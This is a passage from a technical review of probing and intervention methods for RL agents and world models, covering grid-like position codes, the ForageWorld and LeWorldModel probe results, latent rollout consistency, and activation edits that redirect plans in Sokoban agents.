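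A corridor of 15 cells, numbered 0 to 14, shows why this is useful. One module has three units and repeats every three cells, while another has five units and repeats every five. In cell 7, unit 1 of the smaller module and unit 2 of the larger one are active, because 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. Each cell has a different combination, so eight units can distinguish all 15 cells. One step to the right moves the activity along by one unit in each module, wherever the agent is. Dorrell and Whittington argue that this combination of a compact code and a simple update makes grid cells well suited to path integration.

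Linear probes can also miss the position information in codes like this. In the example, the best linear probe for the cell number has an R² of only 0.14, although the eight units determine the position exactly. Each unit in the smaller module is active in five cells, and a weighted sum can't give each combination of two units its own value. A small nonlinear network could decode the position perfectly.

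Banino, Barry and colleagues reported in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018) that units resembling grid cells had developed in an artificial network. They trained a recurrent network to path-integrate from velocity, with simulated place cells as the target. DeepMind (2018) described the resulting units as "strikingly similar" to the grid cells of foraging mammals. The researchers then built this network into a larger agent and trained it by reinforcement learning to find goals. According to Nautilus' *Artificial neural nets grow brainlike navigation cells*, the agent far outperformed agents without grid units and took shortcuts through doors that had previously been closed.

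The network was trained to predict position, so position was bound to be decodable. It was surprising that the network represented position as a lattice, a format nobody had specified. Later work cast doubt on how naturally the lattice emerged.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, the training settings and how the networks had to report their position. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted as having them if just one unit scored high enough.

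The form of the target mattered most. Networks that output plain coordinates, or place-cell activity shaped like simple bumps, did not develop grids. Grids appeared when each target cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, a shape that place cells in the brain do not show. The width of that peak also set the grid spacing. In one search, only one of 1,086 networks with a closely related target shape beat the standard set by the successful shape, and two others with the same settings as that network but different random seeds did not.

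Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete also report that the network of Banino and colleagues produced no grids when they removed dropout. They cite an earlier critique that found the network's hexagonal patterns indistinguishable from smoothed noise. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues defend the conclusion that path-integrating networks almost never develop grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by other means.

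*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units even in an image network with no memory. If that is right, such units can't be a sign of path integration, because a network without memory can't sum its movements. The study also found that grids in recurrent networks depended heavily on the learning rate and on a limit on the size of training updates. Dorrell and Whittington don't think this sensitivity is a fatal objection, because the brain might use the settings that work. They conclude that networks reliably learn grid cells when training combines path integration, a requirement to encode position, and biological constraints such as low, non-negative activity, although the exact set of constraints is still unclear.

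Both sides agree that thousands of networks tracked position accurately without grid-like units, and for probing an agent this matters more than their dispute. It means that the absence of such units is weak evidence about whether an agent represents its own position. Their presence is weak evidence too, because Dorrell and Whittington describe trained networks that have grid-like units but can path-integrate without them, using units with striped patterns of activity.

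Training targets also shape how reinforcement-learning agents represent position. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with only 16 units per layer to find a hidden platform in a simulated pool. Some units came to respond to particular places or directions. Agents developed more place-like units when an auxiliary task required knowledge of location, such as naming the quadrant they were in, and more direction-like units when the task involved direction.

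### ForageWorld and the loss that taught position

ForageWorld provides the clearest evidence that a training target can account for decodable position. In each episode, Simmons-Edler and colleagues placed their agent at the centre of a new 96-by-96-cell arena. It saw 9 by 11 cells at a time, about 1% of the arena, and carried information forward in a recurrent memory of 512 units. Its observations included the health, food, water and energy levels that determined its reward, but not its coordinates.

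The standard agent did not learn about position from reward alone, however. Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave it an additional output that had to estimate its coordinates relative to the start, and added a penalty to its training:

$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$,

where $p_t$ is the true position and $\hat{p}_t$ the estimate. The estimate came from the same hidden state that the agent used to choose actions. The loss had a small weight, 0.025, which they selected to balance performance against how well the network encoded position.

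They then fitted a ridge regression from the hidden state to the agent's position at each of many past and future time offsets. They tested each decoder on the last 25% of the same episodes that supplied its training data, so familiar places may have raised its scores. The chance baseline was the average distance the agent moves over the same number of steps.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode the agent's position relative to the origin above chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Decoding improved over training and was better in networks from which they had pruned 90% of the connections. One decoder worked across many arenas, so it did not rely only on the landmarks of a single arena.

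Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the future predictions as evidence of planning, but an accurate sense of current position could explain much of the result. If the target is the agent's future position, its current position is a good guess, since the agent can't get far in 50 steps and spends about a quarter of its time asleep. If the target is displacement from the current position, as their methods section defines it, current position still helps. An agent near the western edge has little room to move farther west, and these agents often returned to the origin. A decoder given only the true current position would show how much of the future was predictable without a plan.

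Decoding accuracy stayed at chance for egocentric coordinates, which are relative to the agent's body. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as a preference for origin-relative coordinates. That preference is unsurprising, because the auxiliary loss trained the network on exactly those coordinates. Converting between the two systems also requires rotating the coordinates by the agent's heading, which means multiplying position by functions of heading. A linear decoder can't do this even if the hidden state contains both position and heading, so the chance-level score doesn't show that the network lacked the information.

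The most important test was to train agents without the auxiliary loss. Their position could then be decoded only at chance level, and they performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. That difference makes sense if tracking position helps an agent return to distant food and water. In the smallest arena that Simmons-Edler and colleagues considered, 24 by 24 cells, the agent's view would cover about 17% of the area, so searching again would take much less time.

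This result is hard to reconcile with the study's abstract, which credits planning-like behaviour "purely" to "emergent dynamics", and with the caption of its main decoding figure, which describes the position code as revealing emergent memory and planning. These descriptions are misleading about the decodable position code, because the researchers specified the coordinates, supplied the true values during training and penalized errors, and the code disappeared when they removed this loss. They acknowledge this elsewhere, calling the loss essential for spatially interpretable representations and attributing the weaker performance without it to an inability to encode position from the reward objective alone.

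The word is easier to defend for the agents' behaviour. Nobody trained them to explore in widening loops and then return directly to known food patches, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that removing the auxiliary loss had little effect on the agents' movement patterns. They also analysed 7,978 choices of which patch to revisit. The agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. They slightly preferred patches where their position estimates had been less accurate, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe as exploration driven by uncertainty. This interpretation needs caution because the error is measured against the true position, which the agent cannot access.

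If agents without the loss still moved in similar ways, they may have retained information about location that the ridge decoder missed. They could have stored it in a nonlinear form, as in the corridor example, or remembered routes between landmarks instead of coordinates. A nonlinear probe on those agents would be a useful next step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped a fully visible grid from a language model's activations far more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with a linear one. The nonlinear probe still located the agent only coarsely, with an average error of just under two cells on the largest grids.

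Performance in large arenas also doesn't show whether the standard agent relies on its position code. Removing a loss can affect everything the network learns, so the agents trained without it may have differed in more than their knowledge of position. To test for reliance, a researcher would have to train the agent as usual and alter its position code while it forages.

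## Probing world models for position, body pose and velocity

In ForageWorld, the agents' position was decodable only when a training loss targeted it directly. We might expect a world model to represent its agent's body without such help, since it is hard to predict how an action will affect a body without information about the body's position and motion. Several probing studies from 2026 tested this and found that most world models encode position very well and velocity less well, but that a model can encode position almost perfectly and still plan poorly.

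### Three training objectives

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel for their study because the three differ in what the latent state has to predict.

DreamerV3 uses a recurrent state-space model, trained to reconstruct the current observation and predict the reward from its latent state. Every pixel counts towards the reconstruction error, so the latent state tends to keep whatever fills a large part of the image, including scenery irrelevant to the task. Leaving out a small object, even the agent itself, adds little to the error.

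TD-MPC2 trains its latent state to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value (the expected total future reward), but not to reconstruct observations. These targets favour information that affects reward, and the latent state can omit much of the rest. When it acts, TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and uses the value estimate to account for later rewards.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a design that uses neither reconstruction nor reward. An encoder turns each image into a vector $z_t$ of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next vector from recent vectors and actions. The loss is

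$L = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$.

Minimizing the first term alone can lead to collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same vector and prediction becomes trivial. SIGReg prevents this by projecting a batch of vectors $Z$ onto many random directions and penalizing departures from a bell curve along each one. The vectors therefore have to vary, but the loss doesn't specify which facts about the scene they should vary with.

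To act, LeWorldModel needs an image of the goal. A planner samples 300 action sequences, uses the predictor to estimate the final vector each would lead to, and keeps the 30 whose final vectors are closest to the goal's vector. It then samples new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats.

### What probes recover from LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel in three environments. In Two-Room, the agent is a red dot that must pass through a door to reach a target. In Push-T, it is a blue dot that pushes a T-shaped block into place. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm picks up and moves a cube. The model received only images and actions, with no readings from sensors in the arm's joints, so it had to get all its information about the body from the images. The table gives the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

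| Environment | Probed fact | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | Agent position | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Push-T | Agent position | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| | Block position | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| | Block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| OGBench-Cube | Gripper position | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| | Cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| | Arm joint angles | 0.706 | 0.742 |
| | Gripper rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 |
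| | Cube rotation | 0.062 | 0.164 |
| | Arm joint velocities | 0.095 | 0.386 |

The position scores are less impressive than they look because each agent is a coloured dot or an arm in plain view, and Maes and colleagues compare their model with other trained world models, not with raw pixels or an untrained network. The scores show that position information remains after compression into 192 numbers, but not that the model had to compute it.

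A probe can also have a high correlation and still make large errors, because shifting or stretching all its predictions by a constant amount doesn't change the correlation. DINO-WM is a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. A linear probe on it for agent position in Push-T had a correlation of 0.977 but a mean squared error of 1.888. On the scale Maes and colleagues appear to use, always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1.

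The low score for the gripper's rotation reflects a loss in LeWorldModel's encoder. The images must contain the rotation, because a nonlinear probe on DINO-WM reached 0.917 from the same kind of images. DINO-WM represents each image with about 200 times as many tokens, so it has far more room for such details. The missing rotation could also explain why LeWorldModel's joint angles were harder to decode than the gripper's position, since some joints mostly turn the gripper without moving it far.

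The joint velocity results are also odd, because LeWorldModel's encoder sees one image at a time and a still image does not show motion. Even so, the nonlinear probe reached 0.386 on LeWorldModel and 0.852 on DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues credit DINO-WM's advantage to its pretraining, but pretraining cannot recover motion that a frame does not show. The script that generated the training episodes probably moves the arm in similar ways from similar poses, so a probe could guess the velocity from the pose.

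### The gripper and the cube

Probes decoded the robot's gripper and the cube it handles about equally well, with nonlinear scores of 0.998 and 0.999. Zhu and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel and also found 0.999 for both. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the model for 50 epochs instead of 10 and found much lower but still similar scores, 0.897 for the gripper and 0.885 for the cube. The longer training or a different probing protocol may explain the drop. The drop is a reason to give little weight to small differences between papers.

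The scores for gripper and cube position are not independent. While the arm carries the cube, the two are in nearly the same place, so a latent state that encodes one position also reveals the other. Scoring only the frames in which the gripper is far from the cube would be more informative. Even a fair comparison would not show whether the model represents the gripper differently from an object.

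Such comparisons also depend on what the model receives. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, An, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained world models for robot arms on camera images and proprioception, which on their real robot included joint and gripper states. A probe for the arm's pose in such a model could simply recover an input, while an object's position would have to come from the images. Equal probe scores for the arm and the object would therefore mean something different than they do in LeWorldModel, which has to infer both from images.

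An and colleagues also measured which parts of the latent state respond to the robot's actions. For each entry $j$ of the latent vector, they calculated

$w_j = \dfrac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{Var}_a\big([f(z_i, a)]_j\big)$,

where $f$ is the world model's prediction. They took 200 recorded states, sampled 32 actions in each, and measured how much the predicted value of the entry varied with the action. In three simulated tasks, the most responsive 5% of entries accounted for about 20 to 25% of the total. This method needs no labels, and it might seem to pick out the part of the latent state that concerns the robot's own body. But a robot's actions also move the objects it touches, and An and colleagues themselves list the pose of objects among the things that actions influence.

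### A model that left out the ball it controlled

In the two-ball world of Zhu and colleagues, distances between LeWorldModel's latent states reflected the position of the independent white ball but not that of the controlled red ball. Probes confirmed that the latent state contained very little about the red ball. The correlation was 0.997 with a linear probe and 0.9999 with a nonlinear one for the white ball, but only 0.16 and 0.06 for the red ball. The red ball was clearly visible in every image, so the encoder discarded its position.

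The loss allows this because a latent state that contains nothing about the red ball leaves nothing about it to predict, and so adds no prediction error. The white ball's movements supply enough variety to satisfy SIGReg. Zhu and colleagues call this failure "physical representation laziness", to distinguish it from collapse. Four-step plans succeeded only 1.1% of the time, because a planner that compares latent states can't detect whether the red ball has reached its target.

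Which objects the latent state encoded depended on the scene, so it would be wrong to conclude that these models generally neglect the object under control. With six white balls instead of one, the linear probe scored 0.42 for the red ball and only 0.18 for the white ones. The white balls look identical, so part of their low score may come from labels that treat them as separate objects.

Zhu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding an auxiliary loss that trained a small extra network to predict, from the latent state, sines and cosines calculated from each object's position and size. The red ball's linear score rose to 0.997 and planning success to 92.4%. As in ForageWorld, the position became decodable because training targeted it, but here the target included every ball and did not identify any of them as the agent.

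In Push-T, where LeWorldModel already encoded the scene well, the auxiliary loss mostly made existing information easier to decode linearly. The linear probe's error for the full state fell from 0.057 to 0.030, while the nonlinear probe's error rose slightly, from 0.0055 to 0.0058. Zhu and colleagues write that linear decoding got worse and nonlinear decoding improved in Two-Room, but their table shows that both errors fell.

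### Good decoding and bad plans in Two-Room

Two-Room is the simplest of the environments used to test LeWorldModel, and its state is almost entirely the agent's position. In tests by Maes and colleagues, LeWorldModel matched or beat PLDM, an older model of the same family, on every probe score, but PLDM planned better. DINO-WM also planned better than LeWorldModel, despite a linear probe score of only 0.824.

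Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer models, Sub-JEPA (a variant of LeWorldModel) and their own Delta-JEPA. The second column of the table gives linear probe scores for the agent's position. The third gives scores for a probe that uses the change in the latent state between two steps to predict the change in position.

| Model | Position | Change in position | Successful plans |
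|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.950 | 0.765 | 74.9% |
| PLDM | 0.960 | 0.813 | 93.7% |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.907 | 0.674 | 90.6% |
| Delta-JEPA | 0.998 | 0.992 | 100.0% |

Here LeWorldModel's linear score was 0.01 below PLDM's, though their nonlinear scores were equal at 0.999. Such a small gap is unlikely to explain why one model planned so much worse than the other. Sub-JEPA had the lowest score and still planned far better than LeWorldModel.

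Maes and colleagues infer that a less informative latent state is not the cause of the problem and suggest that the predictor or the planner may be. They also point to SIGReg, which pushes the latent states to spread evenly across 192 dimensions, although the scene varies along hardly more than two.

This could matter because a probe and a planner use the latent state differently. A probe can pick out the few directions that encode position, while the planner uses the total distance between two vectors, which depends on every direction. If most of the 192 dimensions vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's position, position will be easy to decode but latent distance will be a poor guide to how far apart two positions are. Zhu and colleagues' version of LeWorldModel fits this account. In Two-Room, its linear probe score was 0.998, but the correlation between latent distance and the true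 distance between positions was only 0.41.

This is probably not the whole explanation, because in a task with a two-jointed arm the same correlation was 0.01 and LeWorldModel's plans still succeeded 84.8% of the time. The correlation is calculated from random pairs of states, but the goals in these tests are typically only 25 steps away, so a planner may succeed even if distances are reliable only between nearby states.

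### Decoding changes instead of states

A probe can score well on position even when the latent state is too imprecise for planning, because a planner has to distinguish actions whose effects differ by a small distance. Suppose the agent's position has a standard deviation of 50 pixels and the probe's typical error is 3 pixels. The R² for position is then 0.996. But if the agent's displacement per step has a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the probe's errors at successive steps are independent, estimating displacement by subtracting successive decoded positions gives an R² of −1. In practice, errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar and partly cancel. Training a probe to predict the displacement itself measures how much precision remains.

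Zhang and colleagues trained Delta-JEPA for this kind of precision. It keeps LeWorldModel's prediction loss but replaces SIGReg with a network $D$ that has to recover the agent's action from the change in the latent state:

$L = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert D(z_{t+1} - z_t) - a_t \rVert^2$.

The full version recovers five actions from the change over five steps. This also discourages collapse, because if all the vectors were identical, the changes would contain no information about the actions.

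In Two-Room, the linear score for changes in position rose from LeWorldModel's 0.765 to 0.992. The agent's action determines its movement unless something blocks it, so if changes in the latent state encode the action, they also encode the movement. The training therefore targeted something close to what probes of the agent's own movement measure. Probes on changes also don't reliably predict planning performance. Sub-JEPA has the lowest score in this column too, but it still planned better than LeWorldModel.

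In Push-T, training on the agent's own actions may have made the model's representation of the block worse. The linear score for the block's position fell from 0.979 with LeWorldModel to 0.929 with Delta-JEPA, while the score for the agent's position rose from 0.991 to 0.998. An action always moves the agent but moves the block only on contact, so Delta-JEPA's new loss relates more directly to the agent. Planning still improved, from 84.5% to 89.1%. In OGBench-Cube, the scores for both the gripper and the cube rose, so representing the body better doesn't have to mean representing objects worse.

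### Velocity and pose in three simple machines

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested all three designs on much simpler bodies. Pendulum is a pole the agent has to swing upright, CartPole is a pole on a cart that moves along a rail, and Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. Apart from Reacher's target, these scenes contain only the body, so nearly every variable is self-related.

They trained each design in two versions, one that received the true positions and velocities as input and one that received images and had to infer them. In the first version, decoding these values mostly checks that the model kept them. In most conditions, the nonlinear probes' error for positions, which include angles, was 0 to 7% of the shuffled-target control's, with little difference between the two versions. For velocities it was 3 to 22%, and the versions trained on images did considerably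 worse.

Another experiment on CartPole varied how much of the motion the models could observe. The last column of the table shows how well each model predicts ten steps ahead, using a measure explained in the next part.

| Model | Input | Velocity error | Ten-step consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 2.3% | 95.2% |
| | Images | 9.5% | 63.8% |
| | Images and true velocity | 8.1% | 37.9% |
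| TD-MPC2 | True state | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| | Three images | 11.5% | 29.6% |
| | Three images and true velocity | 1.9% | 80.8% |
| | One image | 130.6% | 27.7% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| | Three images | 10.2% | 96.7% |
| | Three images and true velocity | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| | One image | 130.4% | 79.4% |

With a single image, the velocity error is about 130% for both models tested. We should expect a high error from a still frame, especially because the test data came from random actions, with no routine from which to guess the motion. An error above 100% means that the probe did worse than a control that had learned to guess typical values, probably because the probe fitted chance patterns in the training data.

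The 10.2% for LeWorldModel with three images doesn't show that any single latent state encodes velocity, because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a probe that reads three consecutive latent states at once for this model. The scores for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are better evidence, because there the probe read only one latent state. That state can contain information from several images, since DreamerV3 carries a memory from step to step and TD-MPC2 encodes three images together.

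Badly chosen labels can make pose look harder to decode than it is. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Reacher, the correlation was above 0.998 for fingertip position but about 0.745 for joint angles. The joint-angle score was practically the same for linear and nonlinear probes, and with and without the auxiliary loss, which suggests that the labels may be the problem. If a joint can turn through a full circle, the same image can match several recorded angles, and no probe can determine which is correct. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided this by decoding the sine and cosine of each angle.

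### Latent rollout consistency

A probe tests what the latent state contains at one moment, but not whether the world model can correctly predict the next latent state, which is the model's main purpose. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Identical latent states must correspond to the same physical state, and predicting forward in latent space must give the same result as letting the environment advance and encoding the resulting state. Probes test the first condition. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency to test the second.

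The model encodes the start of an episode as $z_0$. It then predicts forward using the recorded actions and its own earlier predictions, without seeing any further observations:

$\hat{z}_{t+1} = \hat{f}(\hat{z}_t, a_t)$, with $\hat{z}_0 = z_0$.

Meanwhile, the encoder $h$ processes the real observations $x$ from the same episode. After $H$ steps, the consistency is

$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2\big(h(x_{\le H}, a_{<H}),\ \hat{z}_H\big)$,

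calculated over many episodes. A score of 100% means that the predictions match perfectly, and 0 means that they are no better than always predicting the average latent state. The measure needs no labels or probes, but it has a blind spot. A latent state that leaves out the agent's body can be very easy to predict, so a high score is informative only when probes show that the latent state contains what it should.

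To show that a state can be decodable even when the world model predicts poorly, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built an artificial case with no learned network. A planner controlled CartPole using the true simulator as its world model, and they added random noise to the simulator's predictions. In one version, the latent state was the true physical state, so every probe was perfect by construction. As the noise increased, consistency and reward fell while the probe scores stayed at 1. In another version, they left the predictions exact and added noise to the encoder. Consistency collapsed, but decoding remained good and the reward could stay high, so a low consistency score doesn't always mean that the agent will fail.

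Given images, the trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 models earned high rewards in tasks where their predictions soon drifted away from what happened. In CartPole, TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps was only 29.6%. Adding the true velocity raised it to 80.8%, yet the reward hardly changed. By contrast, LeWorldModel's consistency from images was 96.7%, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute the low reward to the length of the task, because swinging the pole up takes longer than the period over which they measured good predictions.

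They attribute TD-MPC2's success to its reward, value and policy networks, which compensated for poor predictions. When they removed these networks and planned with the latent dynamics alone, the versions trained on true states still earned about 900 out of 1,000 in both Pendulum and CartPole, but the versions trained on images reached only about 550 and 400, respectively.

The same separation appeared in a much larger model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider analysed a version of TD-MPC2 with 317 million parameters, trained on 30 control tasks with 11 different bodies. Its inputs were the bodies' own positions and velocities, so it did not have to infer them from images. Across the 30 tasks, the correlation between reward and consistency after 30 steps was −0.11, not significantly different from zero. On most tasks with a walking body, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with consistency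 close to zero. Consistency was generally lower for tasks with more state variables.

These results are good evidence that an agent can earn a high reward without accurate long-range predictions of its body. They are weaker evidence that accurate predictions don't matter. TD-MPC2 normally plans over three steps, but the comparison with reward used predictions 30 steps ahead, so the shorter predictions it relies on may have been accurate enough. Comparing reward with consistency after three steps would be a fairer test.

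## Testing whether the agent uses the decoded information

A fact can be perfectly decodable from an agent's hidden state without affecting what the agent does. Suppose the agent has three possible actions and scores each one with a weighted sum of the 512 entries in its hidden state $h$. The scores are then $Wh$, where $W$ is a $3 \times 512$ matrix, and changing $h$ along a direction $v$ does not change them if $Wv = 0$. Because $W$ has only three rows, such directions span at least 509 of the 512 dimensions. A fact encoded only along these directions has no effect on the current action, but it could affect later ones, because a recurrent network also computes its next hidden state from $h$.

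A network can contain such unused information for several reasons. Even random weights preserve part of the input, and an auxiliary loss can train the network to encode a fact that the agent never needs. Many agents also estimate future reward from the hidden state but use the estimate only for training, so information about low health could affect the estimate without affecting the agent's actions. The Capture the Flag study reported no interventions on its 200 features, so any of them could have been unused.

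### Erasing, pushing and swapping

An experimenter can erase a fact by giving every hidden state the same probe reading. If $u$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $m$ is the average of $u^\top h$ over many recorded states, the edit is

$h' = h - (u^\top h - m)\,u$.

If the agent uses the fact, removing it should impair the abilities that depend on it and leave the others intact. An agent that loses the information about its position should still avoid walls, but it should have to search for a goal it has already found. If its behavior doesn't change, the agent may not use the fact, but other directions may also carry it, or the network may have recovered it from the next observation. Fitting a new probe after the edit helps to detect the last two problems.

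Pushing adds a chosen amount of the direction instead:

$h' = h + \alpha u$.

This changes the output of a linear probe with weights $w$ by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, so moving the decoded position 3 metres east requires $\alpha = 3/\lVert w \rVert$. If the agent uses the decoded information, it should now act as if the new value were true. This prediction is more demanding than predicting that the agent will perform worse, because damage to the network can easily make an agent worse but will rarely make it take the correct turn for a different corridor.

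In a swap, the experimenter replaces the hidden state with one from another episode in which the fact had a different value. The agent should then behave as the other episode requires. The replacement is a state the network produced, whereas a push can create activations unlike any in training. But a full swap also replaces everything else in memory, so the two episodes should match in other respects. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) combines a swap with an erasure. Its agents typically explored for about 250 steps before their behaviour settled. Starting a new episode with an already settled hidden state cut this to about 50 steps. Randomizing the parts of that state that a correlation analysis had singled out brought the figure back to about 250.

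Every push needs a comparison with random directions of equal size, because any large enough disturbance can change an agent's behaviour. If a disturbance makes an agent with four actions abandon its first choice and pick among the other three at random, it will take the predicted action a third of the time. Random directions can also be too weak a comparison, because in 512 dimensions most of them barely overlap with any given direction the network uses. Pushing along the direction for an unrelated but equally decodable fact is a useful second comparison.

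In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether small recurrent agents use the decoded information. Each agent chooses some of the symbols in a sequence, and the rest are random. It earns a reward only if the finished sequence satisfies a rule, such as containing an even number of 1s, so to do well it has to remember something like "odd so far". Allchin pushed the hidden state from one decoded value towards another and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed as expected from the rule. In seven agents trained with an auxiliary loss for this information, the action changed as expected in 32 to 68% of cases, compared with 0 to 21% for pushes in random directions.

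The results were mixed for five agents trained only on reward, whose sequences had to end in 101. The predicted change occurred in 4 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% for random directions, and in two of the agents it was no more common than with random directions. The agents differed only in their random seeds, so whether an agent uses a fact may vary between training runs. Allchin does not conclude that the two agents ignored the information, since they might have read it along a different direction.

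### Where a Sokoban agent will step

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports the most thorough test of whether an agent uses information about its own future movements. The agent plays Sokoban, pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each action. Each layer holds 32 activations for every square of the grid.

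The researchers fitted probes to predict two facts about each square, namely from which direction, if any, the agent would step onto it again, and in which direction, if any, the agent would push a box off it. Both have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square, while larger ones used a 3-by-3 patch around it. The input baseline was a linear probe on the same part of the board. The table gives the average F1 over the five answers, calculated from the study's separate scores.

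| Probed fact | Area read | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Input baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| | 3 by 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| | 3 by 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat, because one square is rarely enough to predict where the agent will go next. The 3-by-3 baseline is fairer, and the probes still score far higher. The whole board is visible in Sokoban, so a sufficiently powerful network could work out a solution from the input. The probes' success therefore means that the agent has already worked out much of the solution and stored it in a simple form.

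Other probes that read a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later only slightly beat their baseline. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of directions rather than a list of moves.

To test whether the agent follows this map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along it, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route:

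$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$,

where $g_{x,y}$ contains the activations at a square and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for answer $k$. They repeated the "never" edits at every step, so new observations could not simply undo them. A trial succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In a second set of levels, the choice was between a short and a long route for a box. Each set contained 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

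| Edited plan | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, scaled to a similar length, redirected the agent surprisingly often, probably because they disturbed the activations on the short route enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success rate for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors, so a single random vector would have been an unreliable comparison.

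Another experiment rules out the possibility that the edits work only by damaging the agent. In 200 further levels, the agent always blocked its own way by pushing a box into the entrance of a corridor, so it solved none of them. It could solve most of them if the researchers made it wait a few steps first, which gave it more time to compute. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box aside, also let it solve levels it otherwise failed. However, changing only the box's direction in layer 2 worked no better than a random edit. In the levels with two routes, edits that were too strong also failed, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range.

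These results are strong evidence that the agent uses a representation of where it will go. The experiments don't test whether it uses a representation of its current location, which the board shows at every step.

### Finding the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained Sokoban network with the same architecture and worked out much of how it builds its plans. The network's hidden states contain 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them and identified 59 "path channels". A high value at a square in one of these channels usually means that the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from that square.

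The researchers traced the planning process through the network's weights. The first layers mark short path segments beside the boxes, the targets and the agent. Other weights then extend each segment square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and remove it. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. The researchers used this understanding to make a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

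To check their labels, they erased what each group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the channels from the current observation. This removes memory but preserves information available in the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

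Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action by editing either the channels or the directions found by probes. Each score is the share of 10,000 recorded moments at which the edit worked.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Probe direction for the agent's movement | 20.7% |
| Channels for the agent's movement | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
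| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Channels for the next action | 98.9 to 99.7% |

The agent's movement channels affect its action only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. This explains the channels' lower score, but not why the probe did much worse than the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute that gap to probes giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, and conclude that "Probes find a predictive, not causal representation". This conclusion is too broad, because the probe for box movement worked well and probe vectors often redirected the other Sokoban agent. Still, the 20.7% result is a good reason not to treat a failed intervention as proof that the agent doesn't use the information.

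### When a push along the probe's direction fails

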